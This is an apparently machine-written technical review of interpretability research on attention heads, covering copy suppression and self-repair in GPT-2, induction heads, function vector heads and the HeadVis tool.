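L10H7 and L11H10 attend to names in the same way. To test how they affect the output, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of each head's OV matrix, so that the top five tokens were those whose logits the head lowers most. The attended name was among these five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for the average head. The researchers called these two heads negative name movers.

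| | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | L10H7, L11H10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the last word | Mostly to the right name | Mostly to the right name |
| Effect on the attended name | Raises its logit | Lowers its logit |
| Copy score | Above 95% | 98% with the sign reversed |
| Logit difference after path patching | Falls | Rises |

Someone who had only the heat maps would give all five heads the same label, perhaps "finds the indirect object". The label would correctly describe where all five attend, but it would miss that two of them lower the indirect object's probability.

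Guessing a head's role from the model's success at the task can also lead to mistakes. L10H7 attends mostly to the right name and lowers its logit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit that instead calls L10H7 a "subject suppressor", which lowers the logit of the repeated name. That role would make sense in a model that gets the answer right.

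Negative heads are also easy to leave out. Wang and colleagues' full circuit for the task, meaning the set of components that together produce the behaviour, has 26 heads. With all other heads ablated, its logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's. A smaller circuit without the negative heads came within 0.1. It also left out some heads that raise the right name's probability, so the omitted effects presumably cancelled. Someone who only checked whether a circuit matched the model's logit difference would have no reason to include L10H7.

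### From hedging to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model "hedge". Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If only two words are possible and the model lowers the probability of one from 98% to 90%, the penalty rises by 0.09 when that word is correct and falls by 1.61 when the other is. Hedging this way lowers the average penalty if the more probable word is wrong more than about 5% of the time. GPT-2 gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in under 1% of the test sentences, so any benefit from hedging probably comes from other kinds of text.

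McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, a public replica of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They concluded that its main job is to stop the model from repeating words too readily. Their opening example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier components predict at "and" that the next word will be "love", which is already in the text.
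2. L10H7 picks up this prediction and attends from "and" back to "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and other words.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers in layer 9 have already written "Mary" at the last word by layer 10, and L10H7 responds as it would to any predicted word that has appeared before. To check this, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with its value from a sentence with unrelated names. The heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", with a difference in weight of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. They therefore attend to the right name because of the name movers' output, so a heat map of L10H7 partly shows what the model was already about to predict.

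They also checked how often L10H7 acts this way in ordinary text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, the same word was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess passwords", for example, the head lowers the logit of "Adobe" as the next word after "easy-to-guess".

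### Testing L10H7's two circuits

These examples show suppression in selected texts. McDougall and colleagues also looked for it in the head's weights, which are the same for every text. For the OV circuit, they calculated

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ holds the vectors that represent GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, and $W_U$ converts a vector to logits. Each column of the result shows how every token's logit would change if L10H7 attended only to one given token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance.

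Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". Repeating these is normal, so there is less reason to suppress them. The result also holds fairly well outside the idealised calculation. When L10H7 gave a word more than 10% of its attention in real text, that word was among the ten words the head suppressed most 78.24% of the time.

In the QK test, McDougall and colleagues checked whether predicting a word draws the head's attention to that word. The query was the vector from $W_U$ that most directly predicts a token, and the keys were every token's vector after the first MLP. For 95.72% of predicted tokens, the key with the highest attention score came from the same token.

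GPT-2 complicates this test because it uses the same matrix to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. A head that attended to earlier copies of the current word might therefore pass. So McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with a query for the current word instead of the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 responds to predictions.

### Keeping only the proposed mechanism

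Both calculations leave open how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression accounts for. McDougall and colleagues tested this by removing everything else the head does:

1. At each position, rank the tokens in the text so far by how strongly the model predicts them as the next word. Keep what L10H7 takes from the top 5%, and replace its other contributions with averages.
2. From each contribution that remains, keep only the part that lowers the logit of the attended token itself.

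At "and" in the love-and-war example, L10H7 can still lower "love", but it cannot raise "war" or lower an unrelated word. They compared the model's normal predictions with its predictions under this restriction, using the KL divergence, and did the same after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share of the effect that the mechanism preserves is then

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{whole effect removed}}}$$

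where $\overline{D}$ is the average divergence. It came to 76.9%, and to 88.1% in the one per cent of predictions where the head matters most. Applying only the first restriction preserved 95.2%, and applying only the second preserved 81.1%.

This is strong evidence for the label, but many other late heads also kept more than 50% of their effect when McDougall and colleagues applied the restrictions to them. None kept as much as L10H7. The 76.9% figure also depends on the measure. When they looked at how much the error on each prediction changed, regardless of direction, the mechanism accounted for 45%.

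The test also uses the attention weights L10H7 actually produced, except at the positions it filters out. When McDougall and colleagues instead recalculated the attention from the model's predictions alone, they preserved only 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. So they can describe what L10H7 does when it attends to a word better than they can predict how much it will attend.

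Part of the problem is that the QK calculation used idealised inputs, whereas in real text the vector at a word also contains information from its context. Reducing that vector to the idealised version lowered L10H7's attention to important words by a median of 0.09, when the average attention to them was 0.21. The query also contains something besides the predicted word that affects attention, and McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents. They say they have not explained precisely when suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

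Some of the unexplained remainder may be the same behaviour applied to related forms of the attended word. After "prisons", L10H7 can lower the probability of "prison" more than that of "prisons". In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined in real text, the attended word was among the ten most lowered tokens but was not the most lowered. In 90% of those cases, the most lowered token was a related form, such as a singular, a capitalised version or another form of the same verb. The ablation keeps only the effect on the exact token, so it probably removes some of this behaviour.

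Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found the same head by a different method in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Kissane and colleagues found features that lower the logits of words already in the text, and L10H7 contributed most to them.

Hedging may still be the reason training produced copy suppression in L10H7. The head spreads the model's probability over more words. An appendix of "Copy Suppression" reports an analysis in which it reduced overconfidence more than any other head, but also says that removing it makes the model underconfident, which contradicts this. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that such heads may form to correct earlier heads that copy too much, or to counteract an effect of GPT-2's shared matrix, which makes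 each token tend to predict itself. The last explanation cannot be complete, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which do not share the matrix.

### Backup heads

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they knew about. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the altered model and found that other heads were now supplying the right name. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". The negative heads also changed, and L10H7 now slightly favoured the right name.

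McDougall and colleagues explain how two kinds of head compensate for the loss of the name movers' output. That output normally makes the negative heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less. Without it, the negative heads lower the probability of "Mary" less and the backup heads raise it more.

Suppose the name movers add 2.0 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 1.2 and the backup heads add 0.5, for a total of 1.3. After the name movers are removed, the negative heads might subtract only 0.4 and the backup heads add 1.5. The total is then 1.1, so removing heads that contributed 2.0 lowers the logit difference by only 0.2.

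This compensation is called self-repair. In their experiment, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the total change in all the later heads' contributions to L10H7 and L11H10. They understand the backup heads less well. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads, so these heads must respond to another part of that output.

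In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same compensation on their own prompts. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backup heads' reaction protects the answer.

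Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find the backup heads. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one, and a backup head ranked above a non-backup head with a frequency of 0.60, where chance gives 0.5. The figure rose to 0.94 when they ranked heads by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 0.40, so the backups are specific to the name movers. To use this method, researchers must already have found the name movers.

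These "backup" heads seem to be active even when nothing has failed, despite their name. They contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers more evidence. The researchers shifted the outputs of L9H6 and L9H9 in stages from favouring the right name to favouring the other one, and measured each later head's contribution at every stage. If a head switched on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 instead changed roughly in a straight line, contributing more to the right name as the name movers contributed less.

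L10H7 responded seven times as strongly as the next head. L11H10 was an exception because its response was curved, but the curve straightened when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that the second negative head partly compensates for the first. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish a straight line from other smooth curves, and ten heads on one task are a small sample. Still, a smooth response is enough to cast doubt on the idea of a switch. These heads seem to react to the name movers all the time, and ablation makes the reaction visible.

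### Self-repair in ordinary text

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested whether self-repair also occurs outside sentences about two people and a shop, using ordinary training text and several families of models. The paper defines a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

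Many heads in later layers showed such repair. It was incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that a head's average repair is a poor guide to the repair for a particular prediction. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head whose output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the final vector makes that vector smaller. Layer normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges what is left. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the smaller divisor scales everything up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It has fallen by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head has changed its behaviour. In some models, even heads in the last layer show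 self-repair for this reason.

However, normalisation does not explain the backup heads in GPT-2. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scaling fixed, the effect of the known backup heads still grew about 80% as much, and the score for identifying them rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Because of self-repair, an ablation can make important heads look unnecessary, as it did with the three name movers. Ablating L10H7 on the Mary and John sentences makes the head look harmful, although it reduces the model's average error on web text. Path patching prevents other heads from reacting, but it measures only the paths the experimenter chooses.

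### Why the name movers attend to "Mary"

To explain why the name movers prefer "Mary" to "John", Wang and colleagues used path patching again, this time with the name movers' queries as the receiver. Four heads had a large effect: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. From the last word, they attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

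The four heads send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in the heads' outputs from sentences where only one of them had changed. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\, S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{name}}$$

where each signal is 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The position signal comes from earlier heads that detect repetition, including two induction heads.

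This account predicts that GPT-2 should make more errors if both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and GPT-2 then gave the wrong name, "John", a higher probability than "Mary" 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

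Kissane and colleagues studied the position signal by applying sparse autoencoders to layer 5, which contains one of the induction heads. The three features that mattered most for the answer were all active on a repeated word, and which of them was active depended on whether the word had first appeared before or after "and". Wang and colleagues had instead expected the signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name.

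They then tested the idea without the autoencoders. They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they only replaced "and" with "alongside", it kept about 43%. The figure varied with the substitute, from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus", so some of these words seem to have part of the same effect as "and".

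The induction heads attend to the word after the first "John" whether John comes before or after "and", but they pass on different information in the two cases. Their attention patterns would not have shown this difference.

The name "S-inhibition" also fits this finding only partly. Kissane and colleagues examined one path in detail, from layer 5 through L8H6 to the name mover L9H9. In "When Mary and John went", the signal on this path lowers attention to the name after "and", which is John. In "When John and Mary went", it raises attention to the name after "and", which is Mary. Only the first effect inhibits the subject. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in the attention scores along this path, so the description is incomplete, and it covers only one of several such paths. The autoencoders for the later layers were too inaccurate to extend the analysis to the name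 movers and negative heads.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) confirms the importance of the S-inhibition heads. It searched for the smallest set of heads whose activations at the last word, when swapped in from another prompt, are enough to determine GPT-2's answer. Three of the four S-inhibition heads together passed its threshold of 0.9, while no single head in the model scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. The smallest set contains no name movers, even though their attention patterns point most clearly to the answer. Changing the S-inhibition heads can redirect the name movers, but if a name mover is changed directly, the backup and negative heads can compensate.

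## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

Two induction heads provide part of GPT-2's signal about which name is repeated. Elhage and colleagues used the term "induction heads" for heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". For example, in a novel where "Mrs" has always been followed by "Dursley", it makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

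### How an induction head finds the next word

At the second "Mrs", the head has to attend to "Dursley", a word that does not resemble "Mrs" at all. It can do this because of another head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the vector there. The vector at "Dursley" now contains the information that "Mrs" came before it.
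2. When "Mrs" appears again, the induction head computes a query from it. The keys contain the information about preceding tokens, so the best match is "Dursley" and not the earlier "Mrs".
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and has little effect.

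This mechanism needs two layers of attention, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that each key also contains some of the previous token's key:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

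Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. With this change, a head no longer needs an earlier layer to supply information about the previous token. One-layer models normally benefit little from a longer context, but with the modified keys their benefit increased about as abruptly as it does in deeper models. Two-layer models showed the same increase earlier in training than usual.

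A heat map of the induction head shows only part of this mechanism. It correctly highlights "Dursley", but not the "Mrs" before it, which is why the head attends to "Dursley". The previous-token head's heat map is just a diagonal, with no sign that a later head depends on that head's output. Elhage and colleagues add that gradients might miss the earlier "Mrs" too. When a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to that token's key barely alter the weights, so the gradient is small.

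A different mechanism can produce the same heat map. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some heads in GPT-2 use positions instead. An earlier head finds the previous "Mrs" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the induction heads to find out which mechanism GPT-2 small uses on the sentences about Mary and John. Two previous-token heads, L4H11 and L2H2, had a clear effect through the keys, and no head had a significant effect through the queries, which supports the standard mechanism for those sentences.

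### Prefix matching and copying

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they measure on repeated sequences of random tokens. A model cannot use grammar or common phrases to guess the next token in these sequences.

The prefix-matching score comes from the attention pattern. If $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the random tokens and $r'_1, \dots, r'_n$ their second appearance, it is the average weight that each repeated token gives to the token that followed it the first time:

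$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

The copying score comes from the head's output. It is positive if the head raises the logit of the token it attends to and negative if the head lowers that logit. The table shows both scores for three heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

| What the head does in meaningful text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier phrases word for word | 0.75 | 0.89 |
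| Attends to the matching word in a translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Finds earlier examples of the same category | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head matches prefixes better than the literal copying head, but has a much lower copying score. Olsson and colleagues note that the translation head does not always directly raise the logit of the right word, and guess that later layers process its output.

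In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads, often called anti-induction heads, with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. At the second "Mrs", such a head attends to "Dursley", as an induction head would, but makes "Dursley" less likely. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would label it an induction head and wrongly conclude that it makes "Dursley" more likely.

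Copy suppression, the behaviour of GPT-2's L10H7, could produce this combination of scores once induction heads have predicted the next token of a repeated sequence. The head would then score high on prefix matching because of the model's prediction, without matching prefixes itself.

### Testing the standard account in a small model

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues measured how much of two induction heads' behaviour the standard account explains. They used a two-layer model without MLPs, trained on web text. From the attention patterns, they identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, in the second.

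In the standard account, an induction head's query depends on the current token, its value on the token it attends to, and its key on the output of the previous-token head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to test all of these claims together. They ran the original text through the paths that matter under the account and a randomly chosen text through all the other paths into the two induction heads. They compared the model's resulting error on each token with its original error. An account scores 100% if the error never changes, and 0% if it does no better than giving the induction heads only the random text.

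| Information available to the induction heads | Explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2 |
| … plus what other first-layer heads pass on about the same tokens | 48.6 |
| … plus matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2 |
| … plus the identity of the attended token, for head 1.5's keys | 73.5 |

The 28.2% figure makes the standard account look worse than it is. Much of the first improvement comes from letting the same tokens reach the induction heads by another route. Some first-layer heads attend largely to the current position, so they pass on a transformed copy of the token already there. This correction doesn't change the idea that induction heads match one token and copy the next.

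The other two additions change the account more. The first is that induction heads also match on longer stretches of text, so "A1 A2 … B" can work better than "A … B". This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' correction to their own analysis, where a bug had hidden that two of their induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The last addition to the account is that head 1.5 also attends to tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as names, and copies them whatever the current token is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this "parroting", and it is separate from induction. Before they included it, their account left about 24% of the effect unexplained on text where induction helps, but 54% on text where repeating any earlier token helps. So the label "induction head" is correct for head 1.5, but it omits one of the head's functions. Even the final account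 leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained.

### Detecting a repeated name

In GPT-2, the label "induction head" can be correct and still suggest the wrong function on a particular task. On repeated random tokens, the two induction heads pass the tests for prefix matching and copying. In the sentence about Mary and John, they attend to "went", the word after the first "John", so one might expect them to promote "went", which would not help in choosing between the names.

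These two heads help to signal that a name has been repeated. Wang and colleagues tested what this signal contains by patching the outputs of these heads, and of two others that detect repeated tokens, from sentences where the position signal was different. This lowered the logit difference between the names at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position lowered it less than 8% as much. The heads therefore mainly pass on information about the repeated name's position, and hardly any about which name it was.

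Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce this signal, and they skipped checks of the heads' weight matrices that could have confirmed the copying mechanism. The patching results still show that a head's behaviour on random tokens does not determine its role on other inputs.

### Credit for in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues went beyond labelling heads and suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. A model learns in context when it uses earlier parts of its input to make better predictions later on. Their suggestion could be wrong even if the heads are labelled correctly, because induction heads might copy as described but contribute little to in-context learning. Calling an anti-induction head an induction head, by contrast, would be an error in the label itself.

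"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same period in every model tested that had more than one layer.

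In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models and called the evidence there correlational. They pointed out that other mechanisms might have formed at the same time. Many readers still came to see induction heads as the main explanation of few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt.

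### Function vector heads

Function vectors are a rival explanation of few-shot learning. When a prompt contains pairs such as "hot – cold" and "big – small", some heads write a vector that represents the task of finding opposites. Adding this vector to the model's activations on another prompt, one with no examples, can make the model give opposites.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used 45 language tasks in all. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, then inserted this average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled. A head's score is the resulting gain for the right answer:

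$$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the right answer $y$. For induction heads, they used the prefix-matching score alone.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But in most models, the function vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing induction heads can therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

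Yin and Steinhardt tested the models on 19 tasks, with 10 examples in each prompt and 100 prompts per task. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, choosing heads by induction score, by function vector score or at random. They then repeated the ablations with the overlap excluded, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when ablating induction heads, and vice versa.

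| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Function vector heads | Large fall, especially in larger models |
| Induction heads | Smaller fall, but more than for random heads |
| Function vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Still a large fall |
| Induction heads, sparing top function vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |

In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

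The comparison is somewhat biased towards function vector heads, because the researchers selected these for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads only for their attention to random tokens. They used different tasks for scoring and testing, but heads that help on one set of few-shot tasks are likely to help on another. The prefix-matching score also cannot exclude anti-induction heads, which make the copied token less likely. If the ablation removed these along with induction heads, their effects could partly cancel. These objections apply less to the finding that removing many induction heads from large models did no more harm than removing random heads. That finding is good evidence against attributing most few-shot learning to induction heads.

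Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in error between the 50th and 500th tokens. By that measure, removing induction heads still did more damage than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement came from using "in-context learning" for two different things. Induction heads help a model predict later text from earlier text, for example by repeating a name, but this need not help it infer a task from examples. When the task is to give opposites, the model usually can't copy the answer because it isn't in the prompt.

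### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which declined as the function vector scores rose. They found no head that made the opposite change.

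Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model later develop the more powerful function vector mechanism in some of the same heads. Few-shot accuracy starts to improve when induction heads appear, well before function vector heads do, so induction may matter more for few-shot learning early in training than at the end. They did not remove induction heads during training, which would test whether function vector heads need them to develop.

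They also consider that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention also has to serve other purposes. They think this fits less well with the damage from removing function vector heads that have low induction scores. But those heads may not be the ones that changed, and some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so each account may be right about some heads.

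### Tasks that need induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova argued in 2024 that induction heads are essential for matching patterns when a model learns from a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt cite their ablations as showing a significant loss of few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt also saw a loss when they ablated induction heads without excluding those that also carry function vectors, and they attribute such results to these overlapping heads.

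This explanation may hold for tasks such as giving opposites, but it seems less likely to hold for tasks where the model must learn which token follows which. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test with artificial token sequences that models had to learn to predict from the prompt. When the researchers zeroed all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

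That experiment did not separate out heads that also carry function vectors, so it doesn't directly contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But it does show that saying induction heads don't matter for in-context learning would be as much an overstatement as the earlier claim about them.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Random tokens are a good test of literal copying, but they cannot reveal a head that copies whole words or their meanings. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used words and names that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing".

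Feucht and colleagues used a prompt that repeats a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing", but stops just before the word the second time. They patched one head's output at that point into a prompt where the first half was different, then supplied "w" and measured how much the probability of "ax" rose. A head that copies only the next token would help with "w", so a head whose output from before "w" helps with "ax" is probably carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads, and use "token induction heads" for those that copy the next random token.

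The two kinds also attend to different tokens. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window" and concept induction heads to "ane", the end of the word. Feucht and colleagues multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had recommended. In Llama-2-7b, this weighted attention correlated with the causal scores at 0.63 for token copying and 0.44 for concept copying. The attention pattern therefore gives some indication of which type of copying a head does, but it is far from reliable. For example, head 11.2 was among the best token copiers but also attended to the ends of words.

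To test the two roles, the researchers gave models a list of ten words followed by the start of a parallel list, such as their translations. In Llama-2-7b:

- Removing concept induction heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and opposites, but not at copying random tokens.
- Removing token induction heads made it fail at copying random tokens, but not at the tasks that depend on meaning.
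- Copying ordinary English words survived either ablation, since either kind of head can do it.

With 32 token induction heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it had been asked to copy. For example, "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments" became "I have reread my comments". A version of Llama-3 without its token induction heads rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The results were less clear for Pythia, and in all the models the separation was weaker for single-token words.

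These results help reconcile the ablation findings. Yin and Steinhardt chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens, so they mostly removed token induction heads. Feucht and colleagues also found that removing these heads does little harm to tasks based on meaning. A broader kind of induction could still contribute to few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues had proposed something close to this, that induction heads in large models match and copy similar items as well as identical ones.

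Concept induction heads and function vector heads overlap, but they play different roles. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function vector score. To separate the roles, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of Llama-2's top 80 concept induction heads on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child". Patching the outputs of function vector heads instead changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

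### Choosing heads by attention or by effect

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on function vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* They compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity, using puzzles such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". They also removed heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved examples. The table shows the largest average loss of accuracy, after subtracting the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

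| How the researchers ranked the heads | Extra loss (percentage points) | Share of heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer when patched (function vector heads) | 42.6 | 12.5 |
| Similar output for the same pattern in different words or formats | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Similarity to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5 |
| Attention to the repeated words | 11.2 | 15.5 |
| Attention to the word that differs | at most 0.3 | – |

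Removing the function vector heads did the most damage, which is expected because the researchers chose those heads by patching on the same kind of puzzle. The result extends Yin and Steinhardt's finding to much larger models, but choosing the heads this way favours it, as it did in their study.

The last row suggests that attention to the answer can be a poor guide to a head's importance. In "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the answer is "risk", the word that differs. Pinier and colleagues removed 800 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, starting with those whose attention best fitted the profile of a head that attends to the differing word, and accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%. Removing 800 random heads usually brought it below 50%. Random removal presumably hits some of the heads that the model needs for the puzzle, and most of those were evidently not among the heads that best fitted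 the profile.

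## Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku examined across ordinary text

Researchers have named many heads after their behaviour on one kind of text, such as repeated random tokens or sentences about Mary and John. Most text a model processes is different, and the same head may behave differently on it. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study heads across a broad sample of text, and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They found that a head's behaviour on such a sample rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head has several unrelated behaviours, while another's behaviour on the narrow task was a special case of a more general one.

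### What HeadVis shows

A researcher starts with a scatter plot of all the heads, arranged by statistics such as the induction score, which is the prefix-matching score measured on ordinary text. After choosing a head, the researcher can see:

- its attention patterns on texts from the whole dataset, sorted by how strongly it attends;
- the tokens it attends from and to most;
- a plot of its query, key and output vectors, made with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most;
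- a breakdown of an attention score, or of the head's output, into features.

A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that researchers can often describe in words, such as "the current token is a newline". The last view requires a sparse autoencoder or a similar network. According to the documentation Luger and colleagues published with the code, the other views need only the model. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

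### Splitting an attention score into features

The breakdown of attention scores comes from Kamath and colleagues, who wanted to know why a head attends to one position and not another. Leaving out the constant divisor, a head's score for a pair of positions is

$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the vector at the attending position, $x_k$ the vector at the attended position, and $W_{QK}$ the product of the query and key matrices. If features $u_i$ are active at the first position with strengths $\alpha_i$, and features $v_j$ at the second with strengths $\beta_j$, then

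$$s \approx \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \beta_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. The full version adds terms for constants and for whatever the features don't capture, which makes the sum exact.

Suppose the feature "yellow" is active with strength 2 at the attending position and "banana" is active with strength 3 at the attended position. If the head's matrices give this pair an interaction of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If the first feature were "red" instead, with an interaction of −0.4, the pair would subtract 2.4. The difference of 5.4 would change the exponential in the softmax by a factor of about 220.

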